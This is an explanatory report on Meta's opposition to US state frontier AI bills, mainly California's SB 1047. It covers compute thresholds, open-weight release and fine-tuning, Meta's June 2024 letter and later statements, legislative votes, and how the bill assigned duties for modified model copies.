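# Meta's opposition to US state frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 onward

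## What are frontier AI bills, and why do they matter to Meta?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify those models by the computation used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue. These bills focus on rare, very large harms. California's SB 53, the first such bill to become law in the United States, addresses "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages. Most other state AI bills deal with a particular use, such as chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants. Frontier bills place duties on the company that trained the underlying model, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

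Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the few companies large enough to meet such tests. In 2024, unlike its main American rivals, it let anyone download its best models and change them. That year California's legislature took up SB 1047, the first major frontier AI bill. Meta opposed it, mainly because the bill gave the original developer duties over versions of a model that other people had modified.

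### Why states acted and Congress did not

Congress did study the subject, through a House task force led by Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, with 24 members split evenly between the parties. Its December 2024 report contains 66 key findings and 85 recommendations, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). The task force preferred separate rules for each sector and use to one framework for every industry, for example rules on how medical providers use AI to treat patients. That approach leaves little room for a law on model developers as such, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector.

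The states were already used to writing technology law without Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described them as leaders in American AI law and traced the practice to the consumer privacy act that California passed in 2018.

Opponents in Washington then tried twice in 2025 to bar state AI regulation through Congress, but both attempts failed (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that promised federal rules and draft legislation to override state AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the administration can do little to block a state frontier law unless Congress acts. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) still offered California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy.

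### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

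SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the 10^26 threshold. Both bills reserve their strictest requirements for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer.

Meta's biggest model of 2024 fell below SB 1047's threshold. According to Meta's technical paper on Llama 3, the largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta's next models might have exceeded it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that summer that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3.

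Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in a later study of the state bills, a compute threshold can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

A company can offer a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests through an app or an API (a connection for other people's software). The company can then log what users ask, block some requests, close an account, or change and withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights as a file. Anyone with enough hardware can run that file, and the developer cannot recall it, see how people use it or stop them from altering it. Meta and many others call such models "open source", though software developers often reserve that term for releases with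 fewer restrictions.

Meta faced the problem of recalling model weights with its first Llama model. In February 2023, it offered the model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and copies spread from there.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, shows how little a user now needs from the developer. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a person who owns those machines can use it without sending Meta anything. Meta gave this version extra safety training for that reason. The model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), describes the training as protection for a model that runs "without system guardrails". These guardrails are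 filters that a hosting company normally places around a model. The card recommends that users add their own, but no technical measure forces them to.

A licence gives the developer some legal control. The Muse Spark Open licence includes an acceptable use policy and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert says the terms also cover modified versions and the model's outputs. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A developer can enforce even a strict licence only after finding out who broke it.

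Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might use the same technique to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. When a company offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it can inspect the data and the result. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model without asking the developer, and Meta encourages this. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open points developers to a tool for tuning the model further. This is why there was a dispute over SB 1047, which centered on how responsible the original developer should be for what a later one does.

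### Meta's models, from Llama to Muse

By mid-2024 Meta had built its AI strategy around downloadable models. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a licence for commercial use, and the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. On 23 July 2024, five weeks before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, Meta released the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model. A rule about modified copies would therefore affect the core of Meta's AI business.

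That changed in 2026 with Muse Spark, the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new research unit (Kahn, April 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). It was also Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

Meta did not give up open release, however. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open source is the fairer way to develop AI and warning against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

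Meta's strongest models are closed. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, describes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models, available through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta would not say at the launch whether it would open any of the Wonder family. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Fried that the company was "still committed to open source".

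Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open and stated a clearer policy. Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities. The word "generally" leaves Meta free to make exceptions. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) compares this policy with Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them.

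The open-weight argument now applies much less to Meta's own products. It doesn't apply to Muse Wonder while Meta keeps that model's weights on its own servers. It could still matter for Muse Spark Open, but that model's training probably used less compute than the bills' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The rule of thumb for estimating training compute counts only active parameters, and the model uses 42 billion of those for each token. On that basis, Meta would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, some 25 times as many as for the largest Llama 3 model. Outsiders cannot be sure, because the announcement gives no token count and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can add a good deal of compute.

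### How a California bill moves

A bill in California must pass both the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly. SB 1047 went through every stage, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the dates.

A bill goes first to policy committees, which examine its substance, hear witnesses and propose changes. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate's Judiciary Committee approved it by 9 to 0 in April, and the Governmental Organization Committee by 11 to 0. The Appropriations Committee then considers the cost to the state and moves expensive bills to its "suspense file", a holding list. It later decides on all of them in one sitting, and many die there without a public debate. SB 1047 spent ten days on the list in May and came off it with amendments. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for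 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting.

The bill then went through the same steps in the Assembly. The privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 in June, and the judiciary committee approved it 9 to 1 in July. In August the Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 to release the bill from its own suspense file, again with amendments. The full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill returned to the Senate, which approved the changes 30 to 9 the next day.

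SB 1047 reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. An override requires two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override the veto.

FastDemocracy lists ten amended versions of the bill between its introduction and its final text. An objection that applied to the June version may not apply to the one Newsom vetoed, so the date of any company's statement matters.

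### How companies take part

The most formal step is a letter to the bill's author or to a committee. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis that lists the organisations that have declared support or opposition. A company can also declare that it will "oppose unless amended", which means it would drop its opposition if the legislature made certain changes. Its representatives can testify at the hearing too, often for only a minute or two.

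Much lobbying happens in private meetings with legislators and their staff. Companies that employ lobbyists in California must report their total lobbying spending every quarter and name the bills they lobbied on. They do not have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a report that names SB 1047 shows only that the company lobbied on it.

A letter from Meta is better evidence of its position than anything a trade association wrote. Associations send letters on behalf of many members, and readers can seldom tell from the text whether a particular member pressed for the letter or merely went along with it. Companies also make statements to the press, but these can be softer or vaguer than a letter to a committee.

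### The bills

The Carnegie Endowment found that after SB 1047 failed, several state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over it. Another Washington think tank, CSIS, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that a consensus is emerging on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they handle severe risks. Its examples include Illinois SB 315 and a bill in the Massachusetts Senate.

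| Bill | In one line | Course | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of very large models, backed by liability | Senate 32–1 on 21 May 2024; Assembly 48–16 on 28 August 2024 | Dead: Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
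| New York RAISE Act | Transparency and incident reporting, close to SB 53 in its final form | Legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety-framework bill in the line of SB 53 | Before the legislature in 2026 | Ziosi counts Illinois, with New York, among the states where SB 53 inspired a similar framework |
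| Massachusetts Senate bill | Safety-framework bill in the line of SB 53 | Before the legislature in 2026 | A proposal; Ziosi does not name Massachusetts beside New York and Illinois |

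## What did Meta say against SB 1047, and who said it?

Meta first criticised SB 1047 in its own name in late June 2024, when Rob Sherman, a vice president and the company's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Senator Scott Wiener a five-page letter. Wiener had introduced the bill more than four months earlier, and the Senate had passed it about a month before the letter. In early August, Meta's state policy manager discussed the bill with a newspaper's editorial board. At the end of that month, after the legislature passed the bill, Meta issued an unsigned statement. People and groups with ties to Meta also criticised the bill, some before Sherman's letter, but most were not speaking for the company.

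### Sherman's letter

The public knows the letter mainly from press quotations. The fullest are in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, which gives the letter's date only as Tuesday. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* puts the letter in June, and one of the bill's sponsors was answering corporate criticism by Friday 28 June, so Sherman most likely wrote it on 25 June. According to the Examiner, Meta had not publicly opposed state-level AI regulation before.

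Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", but he objected to how the bill pursued it. His broadest charge was that the lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology. He seems to have been referring to the way companies build AI products in layers. One company trains a general model, another fine-tunes it, a third puts it inside an app, and a customer then uses the app for something none of them planned. Sherman thought the bill put too much of the responsibility on the first company.

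He called the result "disproportionate obligations on model developers". GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, explains the concern that Meta could be liable for how someone else used its technology. For example, if a stranger fine-tuned one of Meta's open-weight models and someone else used that version to attack a power grid, the state's attorney general might sue Meta, even though it could not have stopped either of them. How much liability Meta would actually have faced in such a case depends on how the bill defines a model and a modified copy.

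The argument about open release follows from this one. Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and would discourage the release of models like Llama. The Markup summarises Meta's reasoning as being that developers would be less likely to publish their software if they feared being responsible for everything others might do with it. A company could reduce that risk by keeping its model on its own servers, but Meta would then have had to stop offering Llama for download. The Markup put Llama's downloads at more than 300 million.

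Sherman also objected to the safety tests. He said the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", and that no benchmarks were available for the testing it required. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill required developers to write a safety protocol that named specific tests before they trained a large model. The tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill used that term for disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

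Under SB 1047, the developer would choose the tests, and a regulator, auditor or court might later decide that it had chosen badly. Sherman said that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks and methods to use. This objection applied equally to OpenAI and Google, since it did not concern open weights. It was partly an argument for waiting until the methods had settled.

Sherman wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Almost no startup could afford to train a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, but many build their products on models that larger companies give away. If Meta stopped publishing its models, these startups would have to pay another company for access or use weaker ones.

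Sherman argued that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" at a time when the state should promote it. GovTech reports that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill would push companies out of the state.

On 18 June, shortly before the letter, the Assembly privacy committee rewrote much of the bill, adding the audit requirement and narrowing the duty to be able to shut a model down. Some of what Sherman criticised in June had been removed or weakened by the time the bill reached the governor.

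A large part of SB 1047 protected employees who reported dangerous models to the authorities, and the committee had recommended stronger protections in June. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these provisions in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. Meta declined The Markup's request to interview Kevin McKinley, who led the company's public policy work in California.

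### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner. He said he was grateful for feedback and would keep talking to people with different views. He also warned that some in the technology sector opposed every form of AI regulation, "no matter how limited or narrow".

Both denials were accurate, but they addressed stronger claims than the ones Sherman is quoted as making. Sherman argued that large developers would publish fewer models and that small firms would lose access to them, which could happen even if the law did not mention startups or ban anything.

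Wiener told the San Francisco Chronicle that the bill's liability was extremely narrow and that developers would probably face lawsuits over such disasters anyway. He wanted them to test their models first to prevent the disasters. He said he had already met Meta's representatives and had amended the bill to clarify when a company would stop being liable for a model that someone else had substantially changed. He also said that moving a head office out of state would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Companies had threatened to leave over the state's privacy law too, he said, and had stayed.

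Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, which sponsored the bill, told the Chronicle that a company that imposed such a severe risk on the public without good justification should be ready to take responsibility for the consequences. In a statement on 28 June, Economic Security Project Action (2024), whose California branch also sponsored the bill, accused technology leaders of using "monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway lawmakers.

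Both sides compared AI models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the Chronicle that a carmaker is liable when its seat belts fail, and that Meta was trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would make carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Meta's argument depended on cases like Midha's, in which someone changes a product after it is sold, whereas Banafa's seat belt was defective when it left the factory.

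### What Meta said in August

Kevin McKinley met the Los Angeles Times editorial board in early August. The newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) quotes him as saying that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals and his description of the bill, but remained concerned about innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". McKinley also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". To red-line a bill is to mark up its text with proposed changes.

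The remark suggests that Meta thought amendments were unlikely to make the bill acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead sent Assemblymember Buffy Wicks a letter on 23 July proposing specific changes. Wiener said he took Anthropic's concerns into account in the amendments he announced on 15 August, which removed the criminal penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the Los Angeles Times.

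Meta's next known comment came on 29 August, the day the Senate gave the bill final approval. In an unsigned statement quoted by CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news site covering California politics, the company said that SB 1047 would stifle AI development in the state, hurt growth and jobs, and break with California's tradition of supporting open source. It called the bill "well intended but not ready to become law".

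This statement was more general than Sherman's letter. The quoted sentences do not mention the lack of benchmarks or developers' obligations for what other people did with their models. Meta may have thought the amendments had weakened those objections, or it may equally have wanted a statement short enough for reporters to use. FastDemocracy lists further changes to the text on 19 and 22 August. Meta did not publicly explain which provisions of the final version it still found unacceptable.

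Meta openly opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) named Meta and OpenAI as prominent AI companies that opposed it. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, listed Meta with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry opponents who had lobbied in Sacramento on that year's AI bills. Industry coalitions sent Governor Gavin Newsom letters asking for a veto, but no such letter from Meta is publicly known.

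### Did Meta testify?

Meta did not testify at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, a week before Sherman's letter. According to the transcript, published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), each side had two main witnesses, who spoke for two minutes each. Anyone else could then state their name, organisation and position.

The first witness against the bill came from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. The transcript does not name him, but he was probably Carlos Gaitan, the chief executive of Benchmark Labs, who made the same argument to reporters. He conceded that the bill did not cover his firm's models, but he worried about the larger models that small companies adapt. He said nobody could build a business on one if the state might shut it down because other people had misused it. He also pointed out that an arsonist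 could use the same forecast that helps a farmer save water.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business association, was the other opposition witness. She objected to the liability for "downstream misuse", meaning harm done by people who use or build on someone else's model. She said the bill concentrated severe penalties on developers, although they were only one of the parties involved, and that this would discourage companies from developing large models, open or closed. Sherman made much the same argument a week later.

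Representatives of three technology trade groups, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, then registered their opposition, as did several others. BSA, a software association, said it opposed the bill unless it was amended. No one had come to the microphone for Meta by the time the chair asked for anyone else and closed the list.

Ari Kagan, a startup founder speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, said Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar safety measures at an international meeting in Seoul the month before. Wiener cited the same promises in response to people who said the evaluations were impossible. He thought their real concern was liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said nobody had told her directly that they objected to the bill's list of disasters.

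Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also gave the committee evidence on the testing question that Sherman would raise. He said METR took no position on legislation. He estimated that tests for the dangerous abilities described in the bill took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million. That would be a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. But he added that there were still many ways to do the tests, which fits Sherman's complaint that no agreed standard existed.

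Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the data company Databricks, spoke against the bill when the Assembly Judiciary Committee took it up on 2 July. He did not represent Meta, though the company would have welcomed his case for open models. He told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

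There is no good evidence that Meta testified at any other hearing on the bill. In its analysis for the 2 April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the opposition as the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. Meta could still have sent someone to register a position at a later hearing, which takes a single sentence at the microphone.

### Yann LeCun and Meta's employees

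Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024 and one of the best-known researchers in the field, criticised SB 1047 on his personal social media accounts. He argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI but not research and development. He had long dismissed warnings that AI could threaten human survival.

LeCun's position went further than Meta's. If lawmakers should regulate only uses of AI, no frontier AI bill is acceptable, because such bills regulate development. Sherman and McKinley, by contrast, both said Meta shared Wiener's goals. LeCun's seniority gave his posts weight in the debate, but they are evidence of his own views rather than Meta's.

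Some of his colleagues at Meta disagreed with him and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Like him, they were not speaking for the company.

### Groups connected to Meta

The AI Alliance has the closest connection to Meta, which launched it with IBM in December 2023, with more than 50 founding members, to promote open development of AI. The alliance publicly raised concerns about SB 1047 in May 2024, a month before Sherman's letter, and again while Newsom was considering the bill. In the second statement, it said the bill would place undue burdens on open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. Meta made very similar arguments in its own name. Transformer's *Wiener*, an account of a town hall at which the senator defended his bill, described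 the alliance as backed by Meta and IBM.

Meta was also a member of several trade associations that opposed the bill. For two other groups, its membership at the time is unconfirmed.

| Group | Connection to Meta | What it did about SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Meta founded it with IBM | Raised concerns in May 2024 and again before Newsom's decision |
| TechNet | Meta is a member | Registered opposition on 18 June |
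| CCIA | Meta is a member | Registered opposition on 18 June |
| NetChoice | Meta is a member | Signed a joint letter of 28 August asking for a veto |
| Chamber of Progress | Membership in 2024 unconfirmed | Opposed the bill from April; published the joint letter |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Membership in 2024 unconfirmed | Testified on 18 June; asked for a veto on 6 September |

The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight signatories to the joint letter of 28 August. They were trade associations, business groups and think tanks, and Meta was not among them.

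The groups also made arguments that do not appear in Meta's published quotations. One was that states should leave the subject to the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce said this when the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, and a coalition repeated it in a letter of 8 May, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) criticized the bill's "know your customer" rules, which required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who was using it.

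They also went further than Sherman on responsibility for misuse. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected to an early version of the bill that required developers to certify a model as safe before training it. The group said the certification covered harm caused by any user of any app built on the model. The California Chamber told the Assembly privacy committee that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Sherman called the obligations on developers disproportionate, which leaves open whether Meta would have accepted fewer duties.

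## What did SB 1047 require when someone else modified a model?

Under SB 1047, a company that trained a very large model kept some duties over copies that other people modified. Responsibility for a modified copy passed to the person who modified it only if they fine-tuned it with at least 30 percent of the computing that the bill set as the minimum for a covered model. People who made smaller changes had no duties as developers.

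Newsom vetoed SB 1047's enrolled text, the final version passed by both houses. That version kept the basic division of responsibility that Rob Sherman had criticised in Meta's June letter, but changed the standard of care, the cost conditions and the penalties.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

A model counted as a covered model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Salaries and data did not count. A company that owned its chips would have used the price of renting the same amount of computing.

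If the price of 10^26 FLOP fell to $80 million, a model trained with that much compute would no longer be covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the FLOP threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

SB 1047's rules on modified copies applied only to copies of covered models. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, was below the bill's FLOP threshold for covered models, so fine-tuning it would not have created any duties for Meta.

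The developer's safety duties all concerned "critical harm", which had four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
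- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill also excluded some harms. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If someone combined the model with other software, the harm counted only if the model contributed materially to the software's ability to cause it. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model also had to cause or "materially enable" the harm.

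Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains this last condition with the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer did not materially enable the harm. A developer whose model gave real help could be liable, but only if the developer had also broken one of its duties.

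### When a copy became someone else's model

The bill called most copies of a covered model "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by a method other than fine-tuning, such as giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards.

Under SB 1047, a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP remained a derivative of the original model. If the fine-tuning used at least that much computing and the computing cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the fine-tuner became its developer. The Assembly privacy committee's June analysis described this as a switch of responsibility to the fine-tuner.

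The threshold was almost four fifths of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Each person's fine-tuning counted separately. Open models are often modified by several people in turn, and someone who downloads one may not know how much fine-tuning others have done. If ten companies had modified the same model one after another, each using a fifth of the threshold, they would together have used twice the threshold, but none would have become a developer. Calvin expected ordinary common law to stop people from deliberately splitting a single large job in this way.

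Under the enrolled text, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if it met both the FLOP condition and the dollar condition. But the definition of a derivative included the same dollar condition. On a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A fine-tuned copy costing $10 million or less would then be neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

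That was probably a drafting mistake. The June text had only the FLOP limit, and Foley (2024), a law firm, summarised it that way in July. When the legislature added the $10 million figure in August, it seems to have put the same words in both definitions. This confused even lawyers at one firm, whose blog, Inside Global Tech, described fine-tuned derivatives as needing "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the text had "not exceeding". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took the simpler view that responsibility for fine-tuning below $10 million stayed with the original model's developer.

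A court would probably have agreed with Consumer Watchdog. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and releasing the original developer from responsibility for nearly all fine-tuning would have defeated one of those purposes. The definition of critical harm led to much the same result because it included harm that the original covered model materially enabled. The state could have argued that a dangerous copy would not exist without the original.

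### Which duties applied to modified copies

Some of the developer's duties applied only to derivatives it controlled, while others applied to derivatives in general, including copies on other people's computers.

| Duty of the original developer | Copies it controlled | Copies other people controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | Yes | No |
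| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Yes | No |
| Write and follow a safety and security protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it, where reasonably possible | Yes | Yes |
| Not release a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes |
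| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Yes | No |

Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its precautions, its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The tests had to examine whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to explain how the tests dealt with post-training modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model that was dangerous, even through fine-tuning large enough to make that person the new model's developer.

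Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check that it complied with all these duties. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement for the Attorney General. The statement had to include estimates of the harms that derivatives might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

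The bill did not define "controlled". A developer's licence might give it some legal power over a stranger's copy, but the privacy committee clearly took the word to mean practical control. It wrote that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models "they themselves control", and it assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". A developer could install the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that ran its model, without changing the model file.

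### What this meant for open weights

When a company keeps its weights on its own servers, the two groups of duties cover almost the same copies, because the versions that customers fine-tune through its API also stay on those servers. The company can shut those versions down and report incidents involving them.

A company that publishes its model's weights controls only the copies on its own machines, so the shutdown duty would have been fairly easy for Meta to meet. Meta would have had to be able to stop its own training runs, its chatbot and any other copies it ran, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

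The safeguards duty worked differently, because the developer had to meet it before release and it covered copies that other people might make later. An open-weight developer can't add a filter to those copies, so it would have to take precautions in advance, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and having experts try to undo that training through fine-tuning.

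Suppose those experts found that a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning made the model good at helping people make biological weapons. If no available safeguard reduced that risk to a reasonable level, the bill would have prohibited the developer from publishing the weights. The developer might still have been allowed to offer the model through an API, where it could refuse to fine-tune the model for that purpose. Under the enrolled text, developers would have had to take safeguards into account in their tests, so a model's risk would have depended partly on how the developer released it.

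SB 1047 also voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Meta could still have prohibited dangerous uses in its licence and sued people who broke it, but it could not have required everyone who downloaded Llama to accept Meta's liability under the bill.

### How the text changed

The bill was broader in its earliest form. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or one with similar performance. The definition had no cost condition. Any modified copy counted as a derivative, regardless of the amount of fine-tuning. The developer also had to place "reasonable requirements" on people who made derivatives, to stop them from causing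 critical harm.

A developer could avoid many of the duties by certifying before training that the model would have no "hazardous capability", meaning an ability people could use to cause one of the listed disasters. Certifying this honestly was difficult because the model did not exist yet. The developer also had to allow for what outside experts might achieve by fine-tuning it.

Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 June, adding the $100 million condition and the first limit on what counted as a derivative. A copy stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Larger models therefore needed more fine-tuning to pass this threshold.

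The same amendments narrowed the definition of shutdown, which had included all copies and derivatives on any person's computers. Supporters of open models feared that only closed models could comply with the earlier definition, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The new wording limited shutdown to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and it exempted models released under a standard licence that anyone could accept.

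The Assembly privacy committee's rewrite of 18 June replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and limited the shutdown requirement to derivatives the developer controlled. It abolished the exemption for models certified as safe, so every developer of a covered model had to test it. It also removed the duty to place requirements on people who made derivatives.

The committee also found a loophole. Most duties in the earlier text applied to "nonderivative" models, and an exact copy counted as a derivative, so a developer could have copied its own model to another set of machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by applying the duties to "covered models and covered model derivatives", but this also put derivatives made by others more plainly within the developer's duties.

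The legislature published the revised text on 20 June, so it was the current version when Sherman wrote his letter. Later amendments changed several of its provisions.

| Provision | Before June 2024 | Late June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that created a new covered model | None; every modified copy was a derivative | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
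| Main safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
| Compliance document | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without a perjury clause |
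| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |
| Civil penalty without harm or imminent risk | Possible | Probably possible | Not possible |

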